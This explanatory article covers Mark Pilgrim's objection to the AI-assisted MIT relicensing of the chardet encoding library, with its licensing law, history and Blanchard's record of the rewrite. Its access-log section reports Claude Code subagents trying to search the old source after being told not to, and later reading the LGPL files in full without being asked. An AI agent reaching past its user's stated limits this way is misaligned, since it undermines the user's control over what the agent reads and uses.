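# Mark Pilgrim's objection to the AI-assisted relicensing of chardet 7.0

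## What was chardet, and why did its license matter?

chardet is a library for the programming language Python that guesses the character encoding of a text, meaning the scheme that maps its letters and symbols to bytes. Mark Pilgrim, who also wrote several books on Python, created it in 2006 and released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). Under that license anyone may use a library, but modified versions of it must stay under the same terms. Dan Blanchard has looked after chardet for most of the time since. In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, a rewrite made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and changed the license to MIT, which asks for little more than a copyright notice. Within days Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to do this.

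### How a detector guesses

Computers store text as numbers, and programmers have devised many tables, called encodings, for turning characters into numbers. The two bytes C4 E3 (in hexadecimal), for example, represent the character 你 ("you") in GB2312, a Chinese encoding, but "Äã" in Windows-1252, long the usual encoding for Western European languages on Windows. Nothing in those two bytes indicates which reading is correct.

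A detector can start by ruling out any encoding whose rules the bytes break. Blanchard's account of the rewrite reproduces an example with these same two bytes, C4 and E3. In UTF-8, the encoding that most of the web now uses, C4 begins a two-byte character, so the next byte must be a "continuation" byte. E3 isn't one, so the detector rules out UTF-8. The bytes are valid in GB2312, and also in Windows-1252, where almost any byte is legal. To choose among the remaining encodings, the detector uses statistics on how often these characters occur, and follow one another, in ordinary Chinese or ordinary French. In chardet's *Frequently asked questions*, Pilgrim compared this to a fluent reader who sees jumbled letters in a newspaper and knows at once that they aren't English. He concluded that a detector mostly has to recognize the language of a text, and then needs to know which encodings are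 common for that language.

chardet's result is always a guess, given with a confidence score. In an example from version 1.0 in its *Usage* guide, chardet identifies the encoding of Yahoo Japan's home page as EUC-JP with a confidence of 0.99. Similar encodings are harder to tell apart. *chardet 7.7.0* (Blanchard, 2026), the project's description of its October release, gives a French sentence whose bytes are the same in three Western European encodings, which tie at 0.31. Pilgrim advised programmers to trust a text's own encoding label wherever it had one and to guess only as a last resort. His Universal Feed Parser, a library for reading news feeds, called chardet only after every other option had failed.

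### Pilgrim, and the maintainers after him

Pilgrim translated chardet into Python from a C++ detector that Netscape had developed for the browser code that became Mozilla. In the same chardet document, he explained that he had kept the original authors' comments and as much of the original structure as possible, to make it easier to follow later changes in Mozilla's code. Copyright law treats a translation that close as a derivative work, meaning a new work that incorporates protected expression from an earlier one and so needs permission from the earlier work's owner. Mozilla's license gave Pilgrim that permission, subject to its conditions.

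Pilgrim published version 1.0 in 2006 and 1.0.1 in 2008, and worked on a port to Python 3 that he never released. In 2011, he left the internet, deleting his social media accounts and chardet's repository. *The Chardet Controversy*, by the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, recounts that his sites began to return the error code 410, "Gone", which means that a page has been permanently removed.

According to Blanchard, David Cramer, Erik Rose, Toshio Kuratomi and Ian Cordasco picked up the code. Cordasco made a fork (a separately developed copy) called charade, which ran on Python 3. Blanchard merged charade back into chardet and took over maintenance, in 2012 by his own account and in 2013 by some others.

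From then on chardet was close to a one-man project. In *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room*, the developer Luka Kladaric counts nearly 700 commits (recorded changes) by Blanchard, 48 by the next most active contributor, and none by the other two team members since at least 2017. Blanchard added support for 38 languages and dozens of encodings, and replaced some of the older detection rules with statistical models trained on text.

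Pilgrim's code shrank over those years but did not disappear. Blanchard ran git blame, a tool that shows who last changed each line of a program, over the project's whole history. It attributed to Pilgrim all 7,188 lines of version 1.0 and 1,207 lines of version 6.0.0, the last release before the rewrite. These counts also credit Pilgrim with work that began at Netscape and that he translated.

It is hard to tell how many people use chardet, but Blanchard wrote in 2026, after the release of version 7, that it was downloaded over 130 million times a month. Most programmers get chardet only because another package needs it. For years the most important of those packages was Requests, the most popular Python library for fetching things from the web.

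### What the LGPL and MIT licenses allow

By default, copyright law forbids copying or adapting a program without its owner's permission. An open-source license gives everyone that permission, under conditions that vary considerably between licenses. The MIT license is permissive and allows people to do nearly anything with the code, including building it into a closed commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright notice.

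The GNU General Public License (GPL) uses the same legal power to keep software open. Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must release the whole program's source under the GPL. This method is called copyleft. The LGPL is a milder version meant for libraries. A company may call an LGPL library from a closed program without releasing its own source code. But if it changes the library and ships the result, it must offer the changed library and its source under the LGPL, and let customers replace that library with their own version.

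Suppose a firm sells closed-source accounting software that uses chardet 6 to read customers' files. The firm doesn't have to share its accounting code, but if it improves chardet's handling of Thai and ships the improvement, it has to share that improvement on the same terms as chardet 6. With an MIT-licensed chardet, it could keep the improvement to itself.

The LGPL allowed anyone to use chardet, but it still put some people off. In July 2021, Berlin-Taylor and Potiuk replaced chardet in Requests with an MIT-licensed alternative (*Switch LGPL'd chardet for MIT licensed charset_normalizer*, 2021). They thought Requests itself could have an LGPL dependency, but they worried about downstream developers who pack a program and all its libraries into a single file, and who could not be sure whether the LGPL then covered the whole file. Requests still used chardet if a user had installed it.

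The Apache Software Foundation, which publishes several hundred open-source projects, took a stricter position. A member of the committee that runs Apache Airflow explained in a notice to Apache Liminal, *Migrate to the next version of Python `requests` when released*, that because of the LGPL, Apache should not release any software that could not run without chardet.

### Whose consent a new license needed

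A maintainer cannot simply replace the license, because each contributor owns the copyright in the code they wrote unless they have assigned it to someone else. A project that accepts a patch under the LGPL gets only the permission the LGPL gives everyone, which does not include dropping its conditions. To switch to the MIT license, the maintainer must get permission from every copyright holder whose code remains in the project, or remove that code. Some projects avoid this problem by having contributors assign their copyrights to a single owner, but chardet had no such arrangement.

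Mozilla went through relicensing itself in the early 2000s. According to its relicensing FAQ, it wrote to outside contributors individually and changed a file's license only once all of the file's copyright holders had agreed. From September 2001, it generally made permission to relicense a condition of contributing. If owners refused, it planned to look for someone to write replacement code. Blanchard took this last approach in 2026 for the whole chardet library, and he and Pilgrim disagree about whether the replacement was really new.

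The holders in chardet's case were a scattered group. Debian, a Linux distribution whose volunteers keep a copyright file for every package they ship, recorded these for the old code, all under version 2.1 or later of the LGPL:

| Holder | Years in the notice | Part in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Netscape Communications | 1998, 2001, 2005 | Original C++ detector |
| Mozilla Foundation | 2003 | Original C++ detector |
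| Mark Pilgrim | 2006–2008 | Port to Python |
| Ian Cordasco | 2012–2013 | Python 3 fork, later merged back |
| Erik Rose | 2012 | Command-line tool |
| Dan Blanchard | 2013–2022 | Maintenance and later development |

The list is probably too short. Debian also names Shy Shalom and Simon Montagu for another library built on the same Mozilla code. They wrote the parts that recognize Hebrew in 2005, and chardet had Python versions of both parts. The list also omits Cramer and Kuratomi. Getting everyone's consent would have meant finding the Mozilla Foundation, the successors of a defunct browser company, a man who had deliberately made himself unreachable, and an unknown number of people who had made small contributions.

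Accounts differ on the license of the code that Pilgrim started from, and both are partly right. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, describes it as under the Mozilla Public License (MPL), while Blanchard writes that chardet inherited the LGPL from it. According to the header of the main C++ file in Mozilla's detector, recipients could choose MPL 1.1, GPL 2.0 or later, or LGPL 2.1 or later, and delete the other two. Mozilla had adopted this triple license because the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, held that nobody could lawfully distribute a combination of MPL and GPL code. The notice in the old Python files of Pilgrim's port, which names him and Shalom as contributors, lists only the LGPL.

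Returning to Mozilla's C++ code and choosing a different one of its three licenses would not have produced a permissively licensed chardet. The MPL also requires people to share the source of their modifications to the code it covers, so none of the three would have allowed a switch to MIT. Pilgrim's own contribution, like those of the people after him, was available only under the LGPL.

### The standard library

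Blanchard wanted a different license mainly so that chardet could join the Python standard library, the collection of modules that comes with every installation of the language. Users would then get chardet without a separate download, and it would have the endorsement of Python's core developers. Chardet's LGPL license was an obstacle because companies ship Python inside closed products, so the library takes only permissively licensed code. According to the policy Meeker quotes, the Python Software Foundation accepts contributions under the Academic Free License 2.1 or the Apache License 2.0. That list doesn't include MIT or 0BSD, the even looser license to which Blanchard later moved, but Meeker expects that neither would be an obstacle.

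In *Py3 unicode impositions*, a February 2012 post to a Python mailing list, Ochtman (2012) wrote that he would like to see chardet in the standard library but that there were "licensing issues". He had asked Van Lindberg, a lawyer active in the Python community, to look into them, but Lindberg's exchange with people at Mozilla had so far produced no result. In a 2014 discussion on the project's public issue tracker, which Willison cites, Blanchard raised the idea of changing the license.

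Some objections had nothing to do with the license. When the subject came up among Python's core developers in January 2014, Angelico (2014) argued in *Automatic encoding detection* that a detector that silently guesses wrong one time in ten does more harm than a program that crashes one time in ten. He added that a separate package can be updated at any time, whereas updates to the standard library have to wait for the next version of Python.

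Release schedules also dominated the discussion at the Python Language Summit in April 2015. Kenneth Reitz, the lead developer of Requests, came to discuss moving Requests into the standard library, which would have brought in chardet too. He thought chardet was worth adding whether or not Requests was added. Edge (2015) reports in *Adding Requests to the standard library* that most attendees agreed Requests was better off outside the library, because it needed security fixes faster than Python could ship them. Edge records no mention of chardet's license.

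Blanchard recalls that Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, separately asked him on Twitter that year about chardet's dependencies and the stability of its API (the names and parameters other programs use to call it), and that the plan was then dropped because of the LGPL. Only van Rossum's side of the conversation survives because Blanchard has deleted his Twitter account, but Blanchard later gave the same explanation on the project's issue tracker.

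Blanchard's supporters sometimes claim more than these discussions support. The LGPL was enough by itself to keep chardet out, but it is much less clear whether a permissive license would have got it in, because Angelico's objections would have applied equally to an MIT-licensed chardet.

For years, Blanchard saw no way to relicense chardet. When the question came up again in 2021, he answered that "we don't really have a way to relicense it", because the code that chardet came from was LGPL. He added that he would do it if he could. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, mentions that remark alongside the release of version 7.0.0. The two are compatible if Blanchard is right that version 7 contains none of Pilgrim's or Netscape's work. In 2021 he was talking about the old code, and he has not since claimed a right to put that code under MIT.

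## What did Pilgrim object to, and what did Blanchard answer?

Blanchard released version 7.0.0 on 2 March 2026, eight days after version 6.0.0. In chardet's *Changelog* (2026), he described it as a rewrite from scratch under the MIT license. He kept the package's name and API and offered version 7 as a drop-in replacement, meaning that programs written for version 5 or 6 should run on it unchanged. The new functions therefore still accept some old options they no longer use. For example, setting `chunk_size` produces a warning instead of an error.

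According to the same notes, version 7 kept only the API, had a completely different internal design, and was somewhat more accurate than version 6 and up to 41 times as fast. So Blanchard presented the release both as a new program and as the next version of chardet. Pilgrim objected two days later.

### Issue 327

On 4 March, Pilgrim opened issue 327 on the project's GitHub page under the title "No right to relicense this project". He had been absent from the public internet for fifteen years, and Kladaric reports that Jason Scott, an archivist, vouched for his identity. Pilgrim introduced himself as chardet's original author, thanked the current maintainers and everyone else who had improved it, and called the project "Truly a Free Software success story". He then explained his objection and concluded, "I respectfully insist that they revert the project to its original license."

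Pilgrim's request was modest. Blanchard could have met it by putting version 7 under the LGPL, which would have been lawful whichever of them was right about the code. Pilgrim did not ask him to withdraw the new code, give up the project or stop using Claude. But using the LGPL would have meant losing the permissive license Blanchard needed for the Python standard library.

The argument itself takes up a single paragraph. It has five steps, some about fact and some about law:

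1. Anyone who modifies LGPL code must release the result under the LGPL. (Law)
2. The maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code. (Fact)
3. Version 7 is therefore not a clean-room implementation. (Fact)
4. It is therefore irrelevant that the maintainers call it a "complete rewrite". (Law)
5. Using a "fancy code generator" gives them no additional rights. (Law)

Pilgrim concluded that the maintainers had no right to relicense chardet and that doing so was an explicit violation of the LGPL.

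In a clean-room reimplementation, one team studies the original software and describes what it does. A separate team, which has never seen the original code, writes the new version from that description. Blanchard had worked on chardet's code for more than a decade, so he did not meet this standard.

Pilgrim's claim that the rewrite is irrelevant depends on an assumption he did not state. He has to assume that a replacement written by people who know the original program well counts as a modified version of it unless they used a clean room. His conclusion follows if that is true. Otherwise, the maintainers' exposure to the original code leaves the matter open, because someone can know a program well and still write a different one.

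If exposure were enough, Blanchard's years of volunteer work on chardet would prevent him from writing a new encoding detector, an objection Willison recalls seeing in a comment that he could not find again. A supporter of Pilgrim could answer that Blanchard could still have written a detector under the LGPL, or described what he wanted and let someone who had never read chardet write a permissively licensed one.

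### What the LGPL covers

Pilgrim's statement that modified code must stay under the LGPL is a fair summary of section 2 of the license, which SPDX's *GNU Lesser General Public License v2.1 only* reproduces in full. Section 2(c) requires people who distribute a modified version of a library to license the whole of it to everyone, free of charge, under the LGPL. Section 3 lets them switch to the ordinary GPL instead, but the GPL is stricter, so that option did not help Blanchard.

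These conditions apply only to what the license calls a "work based on the Library". Section 0 defines this as the library itself or "any derivative work under copyright law", meaning a work that contains all or part of the library, whether unchanged, modified or translated straightforwardly into another language. Pilgrim's own port of Mozilla's detector was such a translation. In the preamble, the Free Software Foundation (1999) said more simply that a work based on the library "contains code derived from the library".

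The reach of the LGPL therefore depends on copyright law. Under Section 0, the license covers only copying, distribution and modification. It doesn't restrict reading the code or running the library, and it contains no rule about exposure or clean rooms. A developer may run an old version of chardet on a thousand files, record its guesses and use them to test a competing library.

Under section 9, nobody has to accept the LGPL, but nothing else gives people permission to modify or distribute the library. Someone whose program contains nothing belonging to the earlier authors doesn't need their permission. So Blanchard was free to choose MIT if version 7 is not a derivative work of the old chardet. Otherwise, he had no right to distribute it under MIT, and Pilgrim was correct to call the release a violation.

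Kladaric addresses the same question and concludes that, under the license, either the LGPL doesn't apply or Blanchard must restore it. But Blanchard would have a third option if someone found a derived function in version 7. He could replace the function and publish later versions under MIT, although releasing the versions that contained it would still have violated the license.

Even a small amount of derived code could put the whole package under the LGPL. Suppose 200 lines of a 4,000-line rewrite are a reworked version of Pilgrim's code. Under section 2 of the license, the developer could publish the other 3,800 lines separately on any terms, but a package containing all 4,000 would have to be under the LGPL. Blanchard therefore needs every part of the package to be free of the earlier authors' protected work. Facts about an encoding, such as which bytes are legal in it, would not count,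 because copyright does not protect them.

The answer also matters to chardet's users. Under section 10 of the LGPL, everyone who receives a work based on the library automatically gets an LGPL license from the original licensor. If Pilgrim is right, a company that relied on the MIT notice, improved version 7 and shipped it inside a closed product would have to make the improved library's source code available to its customers.

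### What Pilgrim did not allege

Pilgrim did not identify any file, function or passage in version 7 as copied. He did not threaten to sue, and according to Kladaric he took no part in the more than two hundred comments that followed. Corbet expected the new license to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which Corbet thought would be expensive and might not succeed.

Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of both the GPL and the LGPL, saw no basis for concluding that Blanchard had to use the LGPL. In a comment that Willison quoted on 27 March, Fontana wrote that as far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had yet identified protected material from earlier versions in 7.0.0 or offered another workable theory of how the release broke the license. He said he would probably not have chosen the MIT license himself. Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right about copyright.

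Still, Pilgrim's objection was about how the maintainers had worked, so he did not need to find a copied passage. A clean room gives outsiders a reason to believe that a new program is independent without comparing it with the old one line by line, and Blanchard could not give them that reason. It is reasonable to expect a maintainer who drops a copyleft license to show that the code is new, rather than expect the original author to look for copies. But this is an argument about the burden of proof, not evidence that Blanchard or Claude copied anything.

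### Blanchard's first reply

Blanchard answered at length in the same issue. He began by conceding Pilgrim's point that he had had extensive exposure to the old code. He also agreed that a traditional clean room strictly separates people who know the original from those who write the new version, and wrote that "that separation did not exist here". In an update to his article on 6 March, Willison quoted this passage again to make clear that Blanchard was not claiming a pure clean-room rewrite.

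Blanchard disputed what followed from the concession. He argued that developers use clean rooms to make sure new code is not a derivative work of the old. The method is "a means to an end, not the end itself", and he thought he could show by direct measurement that he had reached the same end. He ran JPlag, a plagiarism detector for source code, which found at most 1.29% similarity between version 7 and the previous release. He called the new code "structurally independent" of the old.

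Pilgrim objected that chardet 7.0 was not written in isolation from the original code. Isolation would have given others confidence that nothing was copied, without their having to compare the two versions. Code written with access to the original may still be independent, but someone has to compare the versions to find out, and the conclusion is only as reliable as that comparison. Blanchard admitted that the work was not isolated and offered the code for comparison.

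He then said he had started version 7 from a list of requirements, which included keeping the name chardet and not basing the new version on any GPL or LGPL code. He said he had worked in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree" and had told Claude not to base anything on code under those licenses. He had not written the code by hand, he said, but had been closely involved in designing, reviewing and testing it.

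The statement about access turned out to be too strong. In a longer account published later, *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard reported that Claude had read several of the old source files during the work, some of them at his request. He called the process an approximation of a clean room and "not the real thing".

Blanchard ended his reply to Pilgrim by acknowledging that this was "a new and uncomfortable area" and that people had legitimate questions about it. But he considered the evidence clear that version 7 was an independent work, not a derivative one, and that the MIT license was therefore legitimate.

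The measurement does not establish that conclusion. JPlag can show that two programs share few sequences of code, but whether one is a derivative work of the other is a legal question. A low score helps answer it only if the tool detects the kinds of similarity that matter under copyright law. Blanchard seems to have recognized that the score alone would not persuade everyone, because his longer account also compares the two designs and discusses court decisions.

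### Where they disagree

The use of AI attracted most of the attention, but Pilgrim and Blanchard agree on the legal point Pilgrim raised about it. Pilgrim wrote that a code generator gives the maintainers no additional rights, and Blanchard never said that it did. In his later account, Blanchard wrote that "the legal question has always been about the output, not the tool".

Blanchard did think that using Claude helped him in another way. He had known the old implementation for over a decade, and he expected people to doubt that any code he wrote himself was independent of it. If Claude wrote the code from his specifications, the detailed choices would not come from his memory. He admitted that this did not make the result legally clean, because Claude had been trained on the old chardet. Pilgrim's point about exposure therefore applies to Claude as well as Blanchard, although Pilgrim mentioned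 only the maintainers.

Pilgrim and Blanchard also agree that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL. Blanchard said so in 2021, when he saw no way to relicense the old code.

Pilgrim and Blanchard disagree first of all about whether it matters legally how a developer arrived at the new code. Pilgrim thinks that people who know the old code cannot escape its license by rewriting it, at least without a clean room. Blanchard thinks that only the finished code counts, and that a clean room is one of several ways to show that it is new.

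Even if Blanchard is right about that, he and Pilgrim still disagree about whether version 7 contains protected work by the earlier authors. Anyone can compare the old and new programs, but a court would have to decide which similarities count in law. Blanchard offered evidence for his answer in his first reply, while Pilgrim cited only the maintainers' familiarity with the old code.

Pilgrim and Blanchard also mean different things by "the project". Pilgrim asked the maintainers to return "the project" to its original license, as if chardet had been one continuous thing since 2006. But copyright licenses apply to code, and Blanchard did not change the license of any code he had already released; version 6.0.0 is still available under the LGPL. The Python developer Armin Ronacher, who had wanted a chardet without the LGPL for years, sided with Blanchard on this. He called himself "a very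 biased person" on the subject (Ronacher, 2026). In a passage that Kladaric quotes, he compared a program rewritten from scratch to "a new ship", even if it behaves exactly like the old one.

But Blanchard also kept the name, the API and the version numbering, and he wrote in his requirements that the plan was to replace chardet. Programs that depended on chardet under the LGPL could now receive the new code under MIT through an ordinary update. Copyright law does not settle whether he should have used the name this way, so Pilgrim could have a reason to complain even if he is wrong that the new code is a derivative work.

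## How was version 7.0 written, and how much of the old code did Claude know?

Version 7.0.0 took five days to make, starting on 25 February 2026. Old code could have reached the new program through Claude's context, meaning the text the model can read as it writes, or through its training on public code. The evidence about the context is much better, because Blanchard later published the session transcripts and a log of each time Claude opened old chardet files. He compiled the log himself, but readers can check it against the transcripts.

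### From a list on a phone to a release

Blanchard began with thirteen requirements that he typed on his phone. The new chardet had to keep the name and the API, avoid GPL and LGPL code, score well on chardet's test data, and need no other packages. It had to run on CPython, the standard version of Python, and on PyPy, a faster alternative. Any statistical models had to be trained on datasets available through Hugging Face, a company that hosts them publicly.

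This list also drew on Blanchard's experience with the old program. For example, he ruled out large tables written as Python dictionaries because CPython 3.12 took so long to import them. Version 6.0.0 contained about 282,800 lines of generated language models and roughly 10,600 lines of other code. He was telling Claude what to avoid, but someone who knows a program well can also carry its design into a specification without noticing, which is one reason a clean-room team tries to describe only what the original does.

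Blanchard had technical as well as licensing reasons for a new design. The old chardet used modules called probers, each of which tested the text for a particular encoding. Each new language added more probers that had to process every byte. On his expanded test set, accuracy rose from 65% in version 5.2.0 to 88% in version 6.0.0, but speed fell from 55 files per second to 11.

Blanchard used a brainstorming routine from superpowers, an add-on for Claude Code, to turn the requirements into a design document. A detailed implementation plan, also dated 25 February, followed. According to Willison, the plan works through the rewrite in stages, starting with the tests and moving on to the replacement code.

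Version 7.0 runs text through up to twelve steps in a fixed order. Some look for decisive evidence, such as a byte order mark (a short signature at the start of some Unicode files). Others rule out encodings in which the bytes would be invalid, or score the remaining encodings by how often certain pairs of bytes occur together. Each component has its own commit in the project's public history.

Blanchard started Claude in an empty repository, ruled out LGPL and GPL code, and told it not to look at the existing chardet code. In the new repository's settings, he pre-approved only git commands, which record and inspect versions of a project. He wrote the specification and Claude wrote the program, but both already knew something about the original.

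Blanchard reviewed the code and had Claude revise it. According to a note now in chardet's changelog, for entries marked "via Claude", Blanchard directed the design, reviewed all the output and takes responsibility for it. He had wanted chardet to use several processor cores but changed his mind because the new code was so fast on one that distributing the work cancelled out the gain. Ronacher nevertheless listed support for multiple cores among the differences between the new program and the old one.

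Users found some errors that the review had missed. Version 7.0.1 came out two days after the rewrite and, according to chardet's release notes, stopped the detector from mistaking git commit identifiers for text in UTF-7, an old email encoding.

Blanchard maintains chardet in his spare time and estimates that a rewrite without Claude would have taken months at best. The speed of the rewrite also left him much less time to notice what Claude and its helpers were reading.

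### The access log

Blanchard considers code in the context a greater risk than code in the training data. A model can easily reproduce a file in its context because it has the exact text. Training blends that text with millions of other files, and he argues that the model can't reliably reconstruct it. He therefore organized his log around the context.

Some of the entries involve subagents, which are helper processes that Claude Code starts by itself for part of a task.

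| Date | Old files | Who initiated the access | What Claude took | Who wrote the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Blanchard's local copy of chardet | A subagent; Blanchard refused | Nothing | Many contributors |
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | The era assigned to each encoding | Blanchard (all 9 commits) |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py` and `languages.py` | Blanchard | Links between encodings and languages, character substitutions, rules for Vietnamese | Blanchard (all 31 commits to one, 14 of 17 to the other) |
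| 26 February | `__init__.py`, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | Claude, for a comparison Blanchard wanted | Names, types and default values of parameters | Blanchard gives no count |
| 27 February | `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py`, version 6.0.0, in full | Subagents | A threshold, a table of encoding names, renaming logic, public attributes and function signatures | Blanchard (510 of 567 lines of `universaldetector.py`, by git blame) |

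The first attempt came during the brainstorming session, when a subagent asked for permission to search every file in the copy of chardet on Blanchard's computer. Blanchard refused and interrupted Claude. The subagent then tried to list the contents of the same folder, and he refused that too. He moved the empty repository to a part of the disk away from the old one, and these attempts stopped. But the old code was also on GitHub, and moving the repository did not affect access to it there.

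Later that day, Blanchard himself told Claude to fetch `charsets.py`, which he had written for version 6.0.0, because he wanted version 7 to sort encodings into the same eras. The Windows encodings still common on the web belong to one era, for example, and old Macintosh encodings to another. According to chardet's documentation, programmers can use these eras to restrict which encodings the detector considers, and the detector prefers more modern encodings when scores are very close.

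Deciding which encodings count as modern takes some judgment, whereas an encoding's legal bytes can be looked up. Blanchard's right to reuse the era classification therefore depends on his having made it. The commit history supports his authorship, since all nine commits to the file are his.

Blanchard made a second exception for the code that prepares text for training the language models. He told Claude that he had written all of `create_language_model.py` and was comfortable with Claude looking at it for inspiration. He also pointed Claude to the data in `languages.py`, which records which languages each encoding serves, but said that because of the LGPL it should not copy the code. Other people had made three of the seventeen commits to that file, and he describes these as corrections of typos and type annotations.

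Some of the data is identical in the old and new programs. For example, if an encoding has no curly quotation mark, both programs replace it with a straight one. Blanchard argues there is only one correct substitute, and the new code organizes these substitutions differently. His argument is persuasive for punctuation. The links between encodings and languages took more research, but he says he compiled them himself.

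On 26 February, Blanchard asked Claude to extend a script to compare the new program with versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0. Claude read the old versions' `__init__.py` files to learn which parameters they accepted, so that the script could call them correctly. It found, for example, that version 5.2.0 had no parameter for encoding eras. Blanchard's log records Claude taking only this kind of information from the files, but they also contain working code. In the published version 6.0.0, the file's `detect_all` function goes through the individual probers, skips those that have ruled out their encoding, and compares the others with a minimum score.

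### The read of `universaldetector.py`

Claude's most serious exposure to the old code came on 27 February, while it was adding support for four old options so that existing programs would continue to run. One subagent looked up the options in chardet's published documentation. Another, assigned to research how they worked in version 6, read `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py` in full through a connection to GitHub. Blanchard had not asked for these files to be read, and he writes that this was exactly the kind of exposure he had been trying to avoid.

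According to chardet's *How it works*, `universaldetector.py` is the main entry point for the detection algorithm. The code first looks for a byte order mark. It then checks whether the text is plain ASCII, contains certain escape sequences, or contains bytes above 127, and passes the text to the appropriate probers. If no prober gives a definite answer, the code uses the answer with the highest confidence, as long as that confidence is above 0.20.

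The header in *Source code for chardet.universaldetector* names Netscape as the initial developer of the original code. It credits Pilgrim with the first Python port and Shalom with original C code, and also lists Blanchard and Cordasco as authors. Blanchard acknowledges that the file contains architectural patterns from Mozilla, including how it chooses probers and compares their confidence.

The timing helps Blanchard considerably, because the whole detection engine had already been in the new repository for two days. Claude could not have drawn on this reading when it first wrote the engine, though the text could have influenced the compatibility code in that session and any changes that followed from it. Blanchard adds that this code still had bugs that took weeks to fix, which would be surprising if Claude had copied working code.

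But the log suggests that one overlap came directly from the old code. The old file contains a table of twelve replacements for encoding names, such as CP949 for EUC-KR, and version 7 has a table with matching entries. Blanchard says a programmer would arrive at these independently because they express facts about encodings. He also lists the old table's entries among the things the subagents extracted, so Claude probably took at least some of them from the old file. The information was also available without chardet, since according to a comment above the table, it is based on the WHATWG Encoding Standard, a public specification for browsers.

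### Why 510 of 567 lines is weak evidence

Blanchard can license his own work however he likes, so it matters how much of `universaldetector.py` is his. Git blame attributes 510 of its 567 lines to him, 32 to Pilgrim, and 25 to other contributors. But it attributes each line to the last person who changed it, however small the change. Someone who only renames a variable is listed as the author of every line where the new name appears.

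For example, the detector in older versions of chardet stored the pattern that finds bytes above 127 as `_highBitDetector`. A later version made the pattern a constant called `HIGH_BYTE_DETECTOR`, and by version 6.0.0 the quotation marks around it had changed too. Whoever made the latest of these edits gets credit for the line, although the pattern still matches the same bytes.

The file's author list credits Blanchard with a "major refactoring for 3.0". Refactoring means reorganizing code without changing what it does, and it can lead git blame to attribute many existing lines to the person who reorganized them. Blanchard acknowledges part of this problem. He notes that plain git blame, which he used for the old versions, doesn't follow code from one file to another, so it may undercount Pilgrim's contribution.

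The weakness is even clearer in his results for version 7, where git blame credits Blanchard with all 3,931 lines of the new program, although he says he didn't write the code by hand.

Parts of `universaldetector.py`, such as the encoding eras and the test for binary files, arrived with version 6.0.0, so Pilgrim may not have written most of the file. Finding out how much older work remains would require tracing each part back through earlier versions. The evidence of authorship is stronger for `charsets.py` and `create_language_model.py`, because Blanchard made every commit to them.

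### What stayed out of the context

Blanchard also lists the old files that Claude never opened during the rewrite:

- the files that implement the individual probers, including the one for escape sequences
- the state machines, which check whether a sequence of bytes is legal in an encoding
- the tables of character frequencies and the code that uses them
- the language models, apart from a search for the names of their encodings

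Most of the distinguishing between encodings happened in these files, so their absence is important evidence in his favor. He also makes the stronger claim that none of the core detection code entered the context. That is true only if "core" excludes `universaldetector.py`, which chardet's guide treats as the starting point of detection. The file recognizes byte order marks and plain ASCII by itself and chooses among the probers' results.

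According to Blanchard's log, Claude also had contact with the old project that did not involve opening its source files. It read published documentation and bug reports, some of which contained file names and error traces. It also ran old versions of chardet in isolated environments and observed their output.

### The first account and the later one

Blanchard first said that he had worked "with no access to the old source tree". Most readers would have understood this to mean that Claude never saw old source code, which was wrong from the first day, because Blanchard himself had asked Claude to read three old files. The statement can be defended as a description of that day's setup, since the new repository was empty and he had blocked attempts to read the copy of the old code on his computer.

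Willison spotted one of them almost immediately, pointing out on 5 March that the rewrite plan, which Blanchard had published and linked to, referred to `charsets.py`. Corbet repeated the finding the same day. Blanchard is unlikely to have published the plan if he wanted to hide the access, so the error looks more like carelessness than deception. He may also not have noticed at the time that subagents read the old code on 27 February. He later wrote that he should have set stricter limits and had not expected subagents to look for the old code, although he had already stopped one from doing so on the first day.

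The later account is therefore more useful than the first, and less favorable to Blanchard. It is also more accurate than some descriptions by other people. Claude read at least five old source files, including one with the code that coordinated the old detector. The summary by dahlia in *AI Reimplementation of chardet Library Raises Questions About Copyleft Erosion* describes Claude as working from only the API and the test suite, which would have been much closer to a clean room.

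### The tests and their data

Version 7 also depended on the old project's test data to measure success, and Blanchard required high accuracy on it. Each test pairs a piece of text with the encoding the detector should report. Claude could run the new program on these files, see where it failed and improve it without looking at how the old program got the right answers. Blanchard's log lists no old test code among the source files Claude read.

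The license of the test data is less clear, because chardet's *Contributing* guide does not state one. According to the guide, the tests download the data from a separate repository the first time a developer runs them, and git leaves the downloaded files out of the main repository. A sample text normally belongs to whoever wrote it, who may have no connection with chardet. But version 7 uses these files to check its answers, so their license hardly affects who owns the detector's code. The data would matter more if the package included the texts or if chardet's statistical models had been trained on them.

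Ahmed Tahri, who wrote charset-normalizer, the library that replaced chardet in Requests, says the models did learn from test files. He accuses the chardet project of importing files from his project, training and benchmarking on them, and then claiming better accuracy on those same files. If he is right, chardet's accuracy figures are too high, because a program usually does better on examples from its training than on new ones. Blanchard's requirements called for training data from Hugging Face, which is evidence against Tahri's claim but does not establish which files Blanchard eventually used. Either way, charset-normalizer is under the MIT license, so this complaint does not help Pilgrim's case under the LGPL.

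### What Claude knew from training

Even if Claude had opened none of the old files, it would still have had some knowledge of chardet from its training. Willison thought Anthropic had very likely trained Claude on chardet but saw no way to confirm it, while Corbet wrote that the training data surely included it. Blanchard now states this as fact, and he tested how much of the old code Claude knew.

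Blanchard asked Claude to describe chardet's architecture in as much detail as possible, without searching the web or running any commands, and published the answer as *chardet architecture regurgitation*. Claude explained how the main detector passed text to groups of probers and chose the result with the highest confidence. It traced the Chinese for "hello, world" byte by byte through several encodings and showed how character frequencies would break a tie between them. It also gave the 0.2 confidence threshold below which chardet normally discards results.

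Blanchard compared Claude's answer with version 5.2.0, the latest release available when Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.6. Claude got the broad design right, but it arranged the prober classes incorrectly, left out at least three of them, and gave the wrong formula for confidence in UTF-8.

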